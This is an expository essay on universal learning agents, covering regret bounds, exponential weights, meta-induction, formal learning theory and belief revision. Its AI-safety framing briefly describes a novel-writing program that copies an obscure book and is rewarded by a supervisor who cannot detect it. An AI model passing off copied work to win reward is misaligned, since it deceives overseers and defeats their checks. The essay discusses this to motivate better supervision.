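# Whether a universal learning agent can match the justified conclusions of every specialised agent in a class

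## The question and the terms it needs

A universal agent is a single learner that aims to do at least nearly as well as every member of a stated class of agents. The members are usually specialists, each good on one kind of question and silent or poor on others. Several fields study whether such an agent can exist. Learning theorists ask how a forecaster can keep up with the best of many advisers, and logicians ask how much confidence a reasoner may place in an unproved statement. Researchers in algorithmic information theory, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that produces them, ask how well one method can predict every sequence that a program could generate. Philosophers ask the older question of what separates knowledge from a lucky guess.

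The question has practical importance for AI safety. Suppose a company trains a program to write novels, and the program copies passages from an obscure book. A supervisor who cannot search every book will reward the copy as original work, even if the supervisor is more capable than the program in most ways. A supervisor who knew everything the program had learned would catch the copying.

### Three specialists and one question

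Specialised agents might approach the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, in different ways. One studies fixed-point theorems, which show that certain processes leave some state unchanged, and which logicians use to study systems that reason about themselves. Another studies neural networks, and a third tries to predict how democratic institutions will respond. The universal agent must match all the justified conclusions these agents reach.

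Matching the justified conclusions of all three specialists takes more than copying the best one. Suppose the mathematician has proved that one kind of safety guarantee is impossible, the student of neural networks has measured how often current systems misbehave in tests, and the political forecaster has good grounds to expect new legislation within two years. Each of these findings bears on the question about catastrophe without answering it, and an agent that copied one specialist would lose what the other two know. Averaging their opinions does not work either, because the mathematician has no opinion about legislation. Their grounds also differ in kind. A colleague can check a proof line by line and a laboratory can repeat an experiment, but the forecast rests on comparison with earlier cases that were never quite the same.

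### Why the class needs a limit

No fixed agent can match every possible agent. For any agent, we can describe a rival that contains a complete copy of it and then spends another thousand years of computation on the same question, so the rival can reach beliefs that the original never did. A claim of universality therefore has to specify the class of agents it covers, which may be as small as a list of twenty forecasters or as large as all programs that finish within a given time.

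The universal agent's resources can also grow with the class. A universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can run the program of any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown. By analogy, one can look for a family of universal agents, one for each level of computing power, where each member is only slightly more powerful than the specialists it has to match. The difference needs to be small because a supervisor that needed a million times the resources of the system it supervised would be of little practical use.

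### True beliefs and justified ones

A limit on computing power does not rule out lucky guesses, because a short program can print a deep statement. The P versus NP problem in computer science is a clear example. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of those in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check within such a time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

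One program prints "P = NP" and stops, and another prints "P ≠ NP" and stops. One of them is right, and both finish in a fraction of a second, so almost any class defined by a limit on running time includes both. If a universal agent had to know every truth that some member of its class prints, it would have to settle a problem that has been open for more than half a century, just because a one-line program prints the answer. Similarly, ten open yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible lists of answers, so a class with one printing program for each list is certain to contain a program that answers all ten correctly.

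P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, after an autumn of mathematical announcements from AI companies. Anthropic had published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP from 1979, but the proof does not settle P versus NP itself, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. On 25 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His view changed because OpenAI had just claimed a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow with their size. The claim includes a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better, and Aaronson had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier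 to prove than P ≠ NP.

If P ≠ NP is true, Aaronson's expectation and the second program's output were both correct. But Aaronson changed his mind because of what mathematicians found in the meantime, and the program would have printed the same line whatever they found. A universal agent has to do as well as someone with Aaronson's evidence, but it does not have to match the program.

Experts can also be confident with little justification. For decades, Aaronson heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the matrix exponent was 2. He doubted it because he saw no strong argument for 2, although he had none for a higher value either. If OpenAI's proof holds, his colleagues were wrong. But if he is right about the evidence, their confidence would have been excessive even if the exponent had been 2, and a universal agent could have been less confident than they were without failing to match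 a justified conclusion.

A belief can be true well before anyone has full grounds for it. In March 2003, for example, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check its length, but nobody could yet show that no shorter trip existed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the proof that followed. By June researchers had proved that every trip must measure at least 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. On 20 May 2004 this lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that no trip was shorter than Helsgaun's. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

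A program that printed "this is the shortest trip" in March 2003 would have been right, but an agent with only that month's evidence had no grounds for certainty. By June it had grounds for a narrower claim, that any possible saving was tiny. Justification comes in degrees and changes with the evidence, so a universal agent has to match what is justified at each stage.

A belief can be justified even if its holder cannot state the reasons for it. For example, a program might search through many simple rules, keep one that labels a set of old photographs correctly, and apply that rule to a new photograph. Even if nobody understands the rule, its success on the old photographs is a reason to expect the new label to be right, so a universal agent cannot dismiss this program as it dismisses the two printing programs. Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture raises a similar issue. Lean, a program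 that checks formal proofs step by step, accepted the proof, but according to the company's documentation, as reported by NDTV, no human mathematician had checked it. A reader who believes the theorem on that basis is relying on the checker and on the assumption that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of justified belief. The exact theories replace justified belief with something easier to work with. Some treat a lucky guess as information the specialist had before the data arrived. In others, the test is whose beliefs an observer would adopt.

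### Predictors, loss and regret

A predictor is a rule that uses the outcomes seen so far to give a probability for the next one. The outcomes can be anything that comes in a sequence, such as whether it rains on each successive day.

The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A predictor that gave probability 0.8 to what happened loses −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, and one that gave 0.5 loses 1 bit. If the first predictor had instead given 0.8 to the wrong outcome and 0.2 to the right one, it would have lost about 2.32 bits. The loss ranges from zero, when the predictor was certain of the right outcome, to infinity, when it was certain of the wrong one.

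Under this score, the fixed probability with the lowest average loss is the true frequency. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days of a certain type. A predictor that gives rain a probability of 0.8 on those days loses 0.72 bits a day on average. One that always gives 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one that always gives 0.99 loses about 1.34 bits, so unwarranted near-certainty does worse here than even odds.

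Over many predictions the losses add up. If p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities that a predictor gave to what happened on each of n occasions, the total is

L = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

The product on the right is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence, so the total loss is low exactly when this probability is high.

Regret is the universal agent's total loss minus the total loss of the rival it is compared with. Suppose a weather specialist gives probability 0.8 to what happens on each of ten days, for a total loss of about 3.2 bits. A universal agent that knows nothing about weather gives 0.5 each time and loses 10 bits, so its regret is about 6.8 bits. This means the specialist gave the ten-day sequence about 110 times as much probability as the universal agent did. If the universal agent predicts exactly as the specialist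 does from then on, its regret stays at about 6.8 bits, and its regret per day shrinks towards zero. Regret is negative when the universal agent loses less than its rival.

Log loss on a single question does not separate luck from good judgement. If we read each printing program's output as a probability of 1, then once somebody settles P versus NP, the program that happened to be right will have a loss of zero, lower than that of anyone who weighed the evidence and stopped short of certainty. The other program will have an infinite loss, but nobody could have told beforehand from the programs alone which one would be right.

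A predictor is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any requested accuracy and always finishes, however long it takes. For example, the length of the shortest round trip through the 24,978 Swedish places is computable, because a program could compare every possible trip. The program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but it would finish because the number of trips is finite. By contrast, Turing proved that no program can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

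### What "match" could mean

Even an agent that knows strictly more than a specialist cannot guarantee that it will be at least as accurate on every question, which is the most obvious meaning of "matching" the specialist. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3. A colleague with the same records also knows that the air pressure is falling, and therefore gives 0.6. If the day stays dry, the forecaster's log loss is about 0.51 bits and the colleague's is 1.32. The colleague used the extra fact sensibly, but it raised the probability of rain on a dry day.

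How often answers arrive also matters. A neural network researcher gets a result from every experiment, so one can add up losses and compare them. A mathematician may wait decades for a single proof. The question about existential catastrophe will have at most one answer, and if it is yes, there may be nobody alive to calculate the loss.

"Match" has four weaker readings that can be made exact. In the first, the universal agent predicts as well as the specialist from some point on, with no guarantee about when that point will come. In the second, the agent's regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds a specialist's, stays below a stated bound for each specialist throughout the run. In the third, no specialist in the class can find a systematic error in the agent's probabilities and keep winning bets against them. In the fourth, an observer who learns what the agent and the specialist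 each believe will adopt the agent's answer.

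## Never doing much worse than the best expert

Learning theorists can guarantee a small regret against every member of a class, using a method simple enough to work by hand. They call the members experts, and an expert can be any predictor, such as a person, a program or a fixed rule.

### The mixture and its bound

Each expert i starts with a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. Three experts might get 1/3 each. A numbered list of experts can also be infinite, because weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on still add up to 1.

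The mixture predicts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. After each outcome it updates the weights:

new weight of i = old weight of i × (probability i gave to the outcome) ÷ (probability the mixture gave to the outcome)

An expert therefore gains weight when it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave less. This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. However, the guarantee below does not require any expert to be right.

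Write Pᵢ(x) for the probability that expert i gave to a whole sequence of outcomes x, and M(x) for the probability the mixture gave to it. When we multiply the mixture's predictions together, the divisions cancel, and M(x) is the sum of w(i) × Pᵢ(x) over all the experts. The bound follows in three lines, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction*:

M(x) ≥ w(i) × Pᵢ(x), because no term in the sum is negative.

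−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i), taking minus the logarithm of both sides.

Regret against expert i ≤ −log₂ w(i), because the total log losses are −log₂ M(x) and −log₂ Pᵢ(x).

The proof assumes nothing about x, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes to make the mixture look bad.

Suppose three forecasters give the probability of rain on each of four days. A always gives 0.8, B always 0.5 and C always 0.2. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1/3. It rains every day except the third.

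| Day | Weights of A, B, C before the outcome | Mixture's probability of rain | Outcome | Mixture's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | rain | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.62 | rain | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.27, 0.04 | 0.69 | dry | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.60 | rain | 0.73 |

After the first day, for example, A's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.53. In total, the mixture loses 4.13 bits, A loses 3.29, B 4.00 and C 7.29. The mixture's regret is therefore 0.84 bits against A, 0.13 against B and −3.16 against C, all below the bound of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

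The regret against A would have reached 1.58 bits if B and C had both been certain that the first day would be dry. The mixture would have given the rain on that day a third of the probability that A gave it. The weights of B and C would then have fallen to zero, and the mixture's predictions would have matched A's from then on.

The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With equal weights, it is about 10 bits for a thousand experts and 20 bits for a million. It does not grow with the number of rounds, so a regret of 10 bits over 10,000 rounds is a thousandth of a bit per round. If the list of experts is infinite and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the regret against the tenth expert is at most 10 bits. The same idea extends to a list of all programs, although computability then becomes a problem.

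The mixture can never have a lower total log loss than the best expert, because M(x) is an average of the experts' probabilities and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If one specialist forecasts well in summer and another in winter, the mixture is only guaranteed a total loss close to that of the better one over the whole year. For the mixture to do well in both seasons, the pool needs another expert that follows the first specialist in summer and the second in winter.

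### When losses lie between 0 and 1

Unlike log loss, many practical scores have an upper limit, such as the absolute difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry as 0. The standard method for losses between 0 and 1 is exponential weights, which *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) traces to work by Vovk in 1990. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × the expert's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η determines how quickly weight moves away from experts that do badly. With η = 1 and log loss in natural logarithms, e^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, so the earlier mixture is a special case.

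The regret bound combines two inequalities, one of which bounds the total mix loss. The mix loss in each round is −(1/η) times the natural logarithm of the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts. With N experts that start with equal weights, the total mix loss exceeds any expert's total loss by at most (ln N)/η. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves this bound with much the same argument as for log loss.

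The learner does not actually incur the mix loss. If the loss is convex, meaning that an average of several predictions never does worse than the average of their losses, then the learner loses at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about quantities that stay within a fixed range, implies that this average exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 in each round. Over T rounds we get

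regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

If η is too small, the learner is slow to recognise good experts, and if it is too large, the learner overreacts to single rounds. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186 units, or 0.019 a round. Unlike the bound for log loss, this bound grows with the number of rounds, though less than proportionally. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* states that no method can improve on this rate for convex losses between 0 and 1 in general, although some of these losses, such as squared error, allow a constant bound.

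Averaging makes these guarantees possible. Suppose one expert always predicts rain, another always predicts dry weather, and the learner has to say yes or no to rain. An adversary who knows the learner's rule can make it wrong every day, even if the rule is to copy whichever expert has the best record so far. After 100 days the learner has made 100 mistakes, while one of the two experts has made at most 50. The learner can avoid this by giving rain a probability of 0.5 instead of answering yes or no. It can also pick an expert at random, with probabilities set by the weights, but then the guarantee covers only its expected loss and assumes that the outcomes do not depend on the random choice.

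### From Reichenbach to Schurz

Some philosophers have used these theorems to address David Hume's problem of induction. Induction projects observed patterns onto unobserved cases. It has worked well so far, but treating that as a reason to trust it in the future is itself inductive reasoning. The same kind of circular argument would support counter-induction, which expects patterns to reverse. Counter-induction has always failed, so by its own rule it should now succeed.

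In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method will. His rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. The rule will find the limit of that frequency if there is one, and if there isn't, Reichenbach argued, no method can succeed, so we lose nothing by using induction. Philosophers call this argument a vindication, because it defends the use of induction without showing that induction works.

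*Epistemic Engineering* (Feldbacher-Escamilla, 2019) explains two problems with the argument. First, it supports endlessly many other rules equally well, because they also find the limit. One such rule says 0.9 for the first million days and copies Reichenbach's rule afterwards. Second, the argument doesn't cover sequences with no limiting frequency, even though some of them are easy to predict. An example is one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every digit. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice when another method kept succeeding and would come to trust its predictions, but he never worked out how to judge both the events and the methods with one rule.

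Gerhard Schurz works this out by separating the two levels. Object-induction makes predictions about events, and meta-induction weights the available prediction methods by their track records. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Meta-induction is optimal. On every possible sequence of events, it does about as well as the best method in the pool.
2. So far, object-induction has in fact been the most successful method in the pool.
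3. Meta-induction therefore gives object-induction the most weight at present, which justifies us in relying on it.

The first premise is a theorem about a version of exponential weights. In Schurz (2024), *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, the learning rate falls over time, so the number of rounds need not be known in advance. After n rounds with N methods, the regret per round is at most 1.77 × √(ln N / n). With 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.047, compared with 0.019 when the number of rounds is known from the start.

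The second premise is a claim about history. Sterkenburg suggests reading "object-induction" as the scientific method, which competes with alternatives such as horoscopes. The argument then avoids Hume's circle, because the theorem holds however the future turns out and the second premise describes only the past.

However, the argument needs a stronger second premise, because even if object-induction has more weight than any single rival, the rivals together can outweigh it. Under log loss, with equal starting weights and 1,000 rivals that have identical records, object-induction holds 90 per cent of the weight only if its total loss is about 13 bits lower than each rival's. Sterkenburg accepts that a large enough lead would make the predictions of meta-induction and object-induction nearly the same, but he leaves open whether science has such a lead.

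### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the best available method may still be bad. If every expert in the pool gives 0.5 every day, so will the mixture, even when the weather follows a simple pattern. Schurz accepts this and claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the available methods, not that it is reliable. He recommends applying it on top of one's other methods while continuing to look for better ones (Schurz 2023, *In Search for Optimal Methods*).

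Schurz also separates using a method from believing what it predicts. If the best method barely beats guessing, a person can follow it and still suspend judgement about whether it will rain. But someone who has to act will behave as if they had some probability in mind, and Schurz argues that they should adopt the probability that meta-induction yields. This seems right as advice for action, but it gives Hume's critics less than they hoped for, because it doesn't guarantee that the probability is any good.

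Another difficulty is that the theorem compares meta-induction only with accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions and track records the learner can see. Schurz argues that inaccessible methods are irrelevant to what a person should believe, since nobody can follow a method without knowing what it predicts. The learner need not understand how a method works, so even a real clairvoyant would count if the predictions were available. Accessibility also matters for the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (2021) reviews their consequences for meta-induction in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*.

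New methods also appear over time. In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that Schurz needs a form of optimality that handles an expanding pool. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound for a fixed pool suggests why the growth rate matters. With N methods and n rounds, the bound depends on ln N divided by n, which shrinks to zero if N grows like n² but not if N doubles every round.

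Some rivals to object-induction have exactly the same track record. Nelson Goodman's work on induction suggests a method that has predicted green emeralds until now and will predict blue ones from tomorrow. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that track records give no basis for choosing between this method and object-induction. Schurz answers that nobody has used such methods. He adds that a learner can track a few basic methods and still compete with every method that switches between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

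The theorem about switching limits how much the learner can lose, but it does not determine what the learner should predict next. Suppose the pool contains only object-induction and the Goodman method, with equal weights. The mixture then gives a probability of 0.5 that the next emerald is green. When it turns out green, the mixture loses one bit, exactly the amount the bound allows. A more confident prediction requires leaving the Goodman method out or giving it a smaller starting weight, and neither choice follows from the theorem. Schurz's appeal to actual practice is therefore the part of his reply that answers Bakshi.

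A related problem arises in Bakshi's discussion of Marie Curie, who inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. The philosopher John Norton considers this a good inference because of background facts about crystals, but meta-induction would not have favoured it, because her method did not yet have a better record than its rivals. A specialist can have good reasons before it has a track record, so an agent that judges specialists only by their past success will be slow to give it credit.

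The hardest step is from past success to future predictions. Sterkenburg thinks the argument can justify following object-induction now, but not as a permanent policy. Suppose object-induction has 90 per cent of the weight today. If we restart the proof of the log-loss bound with today's weights, it shows that from now on, whatever happens, the mixture will lose at most 0.15 bits more than object-induction and at most 13.3 bits more than a rival with a weight of 0.0001. Someone who follows object-induction alone loses the second guarantee and could do far worse if the rival starts to succeed. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also looked for a convincing argument that the justification for meta-induction carries over to object-induction and did not find one.

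Schurz replies that all support from evidence is provisional in this way, including support for scientific theories. He takes more seriously the complaint that the argument covers only the next event. He proposes scoring methods on events far in the future and on past events that their designers did not use, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart. He then asks whether the recommended probabilities stay roughly the same when the order of the observations changes. He concludes that if they do across many tests, and the pool includes methods that would have exposed a changing pattern, we can generalise over periods of the length we have tested. He agrees that this does not justify laws that hold for all time.

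Schurz's argument therefore gives a good reason to keep weighting methods by their records, and to follow science while its record is much better than its rivals'. It still relies on a judgement about which methods belong in the pool.

### What low regret leaves out

Sterkenburg warns that we can't expect the mixture's predictions to converge on the truth whenever some expert's do. Suppose it rains every day. On day t, expert A gives rain a probability of 2^(−1/t), which starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, so its loss that day is 1/t bits. Expert B gives rain a probability of 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a probability of 1 on all other days. Both experts start with a weight of 1/2.

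By the end of day 1,000,000, A has lost about 14.4 bits in total and B has lost 7. B has nearly all the weight, so the mixture gives rain a probability of about 0.50 on that day, while A gives more than 0.999999. The same thing happens on each later power of ten. The mixture's predictions never converge on the truth as A's do, even though the mixture has a lower total loss. A universal agent could have an excellent overall score and still give almost no weight to the specialist that is right on the rare days that matter most. If the agent can recognise those days in advance, it can keep separate weights for them or use experts that abstain on the other days.

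*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that exponential weights requires the learner to see every expert's loss after each round. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Schurz reports that methods for this case still have a regret bound if they adjust the weights by an amount that does not depend on past success, but the bound is somewhat worse.

Without feedback, no learner can guarantee a loss close to the best expert's. Suppose one expert always predicts 1, the other always predicts 0, and the loss is the absolute difference from the truth. In one possible world every answer is 1, and in another every answer is 0. A learner that never sees an answer must make the same prediction p in both worlds in each round, so it loses 1 − p in one and p in the other. These losses add up to 1 per round, so over 10,000 rounds the learner loses at least 5,000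 units in one of the worlds, while one expert loses nothing. With feedback, exponential weights would keep the regret below 59 units.

The bound guarantees very little on a single question, even if the answer arrives. For 1,000 experts and one round, the bound √(T ln N / 2) is about 1.86, but the loss can never exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 345 rounds.

Suppose one specialist answers the question about existential catastrophe with a probability of 0.01 and another with 0.9. A mixture with equal weights gives 0.455, and it can't improve on that number until the answer is known. The specialists' weights could diverge based on their predictions on other questions, such as whether particular laws passed or how systems behaved in tests. But the regret bound covers only scored questions, so we would need a separate reason to think that skill on those questions carries over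 to this one.

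## Learning whatever can be learned at all

Regret bounds give no guarantee about methods outside the pool of experts. In formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, a universal learner must instead solve every problem that some learner can solve. A learner solves a problem if it settles on the true answer after finitely many changes of mind, whichever of the possible answers is true.

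### Settling on the truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. If she answers "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour, she changes her mind at most once and ends up right in every case, though she may never be certain that her answer is final. If she refuses to go beyond her evidence, she never answers "yes", so she fails if all ravens are black.

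A learner can even choose between hypotheses that no finite amount of evidence could refute. Suppose that either all but finitely many ravens are black, or all but finitely many are white. The ornithologist can start with "black" and switch whenever more than 70 per cent of the ravens she has seen are of the other colour. If the first 1,000 ravens are white and all later ones are black, she switches to "white" at the first raven and back to "black" after 2,334 black ones. The exceptions eventually run out, so she will settle on the correct hypothesis, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

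There are problems that no learner can solve. Suppose an astronomer wants to know how many times a star will flare, and it might go on flaring for ever. If she knew the flares would stop at some point, she could solve the problem by always answering with the number so far. But she doesn't know that, so an adversary who controls the star can defeat any method she uses. He keeps the star quiet until she answers "none", which she must eventually do in case the star never flares. He then makes it flare once, waits until she answers "one", and so on. The star flares for ever and she never stops changing her mind. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, includes an abstract version of this problem among its examples. A universal learner can fail at this problem and still count as universal, because no other learner does better.

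### A universal scientist

*A Universal Inductive Inference Machine* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1989) proves that one computer program can meet this standard for problems in first-order logic, the usual formal language for statements about "all" or "some" objects. In these problems, a scientist starts with a true background theory and wants to know whether some further sentence is true. The objects have names, and the scientist learns all the basic facts about them one at a time, such as whether a comes before b, answering "true" or "false" after each fact.

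For example, suppose the objects are points on a line that has either a first point or a last point, but not both. As a candidate for first point, the scientist can take the point with the alphabetically earliest name among those with no point known to come before them. The candidate for last point is chosen the same way from those with no point known to come after them. The scientist then chooses whichever candidate has the earlier name.

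If b comes before a and a comes before c, the candidates are b for first and c for last, so the scientist answers that there is a first point. If d then turns out to come before b, the candidates are d and c, and the answer changes. If e turns out to come after c, the candidates are d and e, and the answer changes back. If d is the first point, it stays the candidate while every candidate for last point is eventually replaced, so the scientist settles on the right answer.

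By contrast, no scientist can always work out whether a line is dense, meaning that there is a third point between any two. This holds even if the line must have the order of either the integers or the fractions. Suppose a scientist always succeeds with the fractions. Then there is some finite list of facts after which she answers "dense" and keeps that answer whatever else she learns about the fractions. Otherwise an adversary could reveal all the fractions while making her answer "not dense" again and again. But any finite list of facts about order also fits the integers, so the adversary can show her this list and then reveal the rest of the integers. Everything she learns still fits the fractions, so she wrongly answers "dense" for ever.

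Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1992) state in *A Universal Method of Scientific Inquiry* that a scientist can find out whether a sentence is true if and only if the sentence and its negation are each equivalent, given the background theory, to a sentence of the form "there are some objects such that, for all objects, …". "There is a point that comes before all others" has this form, and so does "there is a point that comes after all others", which amounts to its negation in the example. "Not dense" also has this form, because it means there are two points with nothing between them, but "dense" has no equivalent of this form.

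The universal program searches for claims that would settle whether a sentence is true, such as "nothing comes before d". It looks for one unrefuted claim that would make the sentence true and another that would make it false, then answers according to which current claim has survived longer. If the problem is solvable, the program eventually finds a claim for the correct answer that is never refuted, while claims for the wrong answer keep being refuted. The program needs a device that identifies the axioms of the background theory. With it, the program succeeds wherever any scientist can, including scientists whose methods no program could carry out.

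The result fails for second-order logic, which can also make statements about all properties of objects. A single second-order sentence can describe the natural numbers completely, so with that sentence as background theory, every statement of arithmetic has a fixed truth value. For each statement, either the scientist who always prints "true" or the one who always prints "false" is right. To match all the successful scientists, a single program would have to settle on the correct truth value of every statement of arithmetic, which no program can do.

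These trivial scientists resemble the programs that print an answer to P versus NP, and they meet the criterion just by being right. This isn't a problem in first-order logic, because anything that follows from the background theory has a proof that the universal program can find. Osherson and colleagues also showed that, under some technical conditions, no logic that extends first-order logic has a slightly stronger form of universality.

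### Universal ways of changing one's mind

An agent could also rank possible worlds by plausibility and revise the ranking as observations arrive. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) compares three ways of doing this. Conditioning deletes every world that conflicts with the new observation. Lexicographic revision keeps every world but moves all those that fit the observation above all those that don't. Minimal revision takes the most plausible world that fits the observation and moves only that one to the top. Each method otherwise keeps the old order.

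Suppose a patient has one of three diseases. A causes only a fever, B causes only a rash, and C causes both. The doctor ranks A first, B second and C third, but the patient has C. The table shows the doctor's ranking after each symptom appears.

| Method | After "fever" | After "rash" | After "fever" again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | A, C | C | C |
| Lexicographic revision | A, C, B | C, B, A | C, A, B |
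| Minimal revision | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |

With minimal revision, the doctor alternates between A and B forever. Ranking C above A doesn't help. A patient with A shows only a fever, which also fits C, so the doctor never gives up C. Conditioning solves the problem easily, but no ranking makes minimal revision work for all three diseases, so minimal revision is not universal.

Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal in the sense that whenever some learner can identify the actual world, each of them can do so from a suitable starting ranking. The theorem assumes that the sets of possible worlds and observations are finite or countably infinite, that every observation is true, and that every observable truth eventually appears. In *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, Baltag and colleagues extend the result for conditioning from identifying the actual world to answering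 any solvable question about it.

The suitable ranking may have no most plausible world. Suppose a learner wants the length of the shortest round trip through some places, and each observation reports the length of a trip somebody has found, which gives an upper limit. The learner can answer with the shortest length found so far, and will be right once somebody finds the best trip. To get the same answers from conditioning, the learner has to rank each length as less plausible than the next longer one. If the possible lengths have no limit, then no length is the most plausible. If the learner instead started with some length as the most plausible and the true length were greater, every observation would fit the learner's belief, so no observation would correct it.

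Standard theories of belief revision do not allow rankings without a top. Baltag and colleagues proved that without such rankings, no method can be universal if it keeps its beliefs whenever an observation already fits them. So the builder of a universal agent has to give it a good ranking for each problem as well as a good revision method.

Conditioning and lexicographic revision respond differently to false observations. Suppose the patient has B, but a faulty thermometer shows a fever, and a later test shows that there was none. Conditioning deletes B after the first report and can never restore it. Lexicographic revision moves B to the bottom of the ranking (A, C, B) after the first report and back to the top (B, A, C) after the correction. Lexicographic revision remains universal if the agent can observe the absence of a property as well as its presence, there are only finitely many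 errors, and a later observation corrects each one. Conditioning and minimal revision are not universal under these assumptions. But even an agent that uses lexicographic revision can never tell whether an error remains uncorrected.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

In statistical learning theory, a learner succeeds if its average loss shrinks to zero, even if it never settles on the exact truth. In each round of the online version, the learner sees an input, such as a photograph, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. A fixed but unknown function determines the labels, and a possibly random data process produces the inputs. A learning rule is universally consistent for a process if its average loss tends to zero whatever the function is.

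Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, calls a rule optimistically universal if it is universally consistent for every process that allows some rule to be universally consistent. The name comes from the idea that anyone who sets out to learn already assumes learning is possible. If such a rule fails on a process, no other rule could have succeeded on that process for every function. Another rule might still have succeeded by luck on the actual function, but success on one function does not count as universal consistency.

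Some processes are impossible to learn from. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the function can be anything, the earlier labels give no information about the next one. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved which processes allow learning when the loss has an upper limit. Learning is possible exactly when, however the possible inputs are divided into a finite or infinite list of regions, the number of regions visited in T rounds grows more slowly than T. Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet this condition, but the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on does not, because each number can be its own region. According to *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022), the learnable processes also go well beyond stationary ones, whose statistical properties stay the same over time.

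Blanchard also found a single rule that works for all these processes, solving a problem for which Hanneke had offered $5,000. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar past input, is not optimistically universal because one misleading input can be the nearest neighbour of any number of later ones. Blanchard's rule deletes each past input after using it twice, so a misleading input can cause at most two errors.

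The answer depends on the feedback and the loss. Hanneke considered learners that see no more labels after a training period. An optimistically universal rule exists if the learner can keep adjusting to the new inputs, but not if it has to fix its predictions when training ends. If the loss has no upper limit, learning is possible only for processes that visit finitely many distinct inputs, and memorising the labels is enough. Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable, so the learner has to assume that it is.

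Knowing more about the function can make a universal rule impossible. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) gives the example of threshold functions, which label a number "yes" if it is at or above an unknown threshold and "no" otherwise. For every process, some rule learns every threshold, but no single rule does so for all processes. Restricting the functions makes more processes learnable, so a universal rule has to match more specialised rules.

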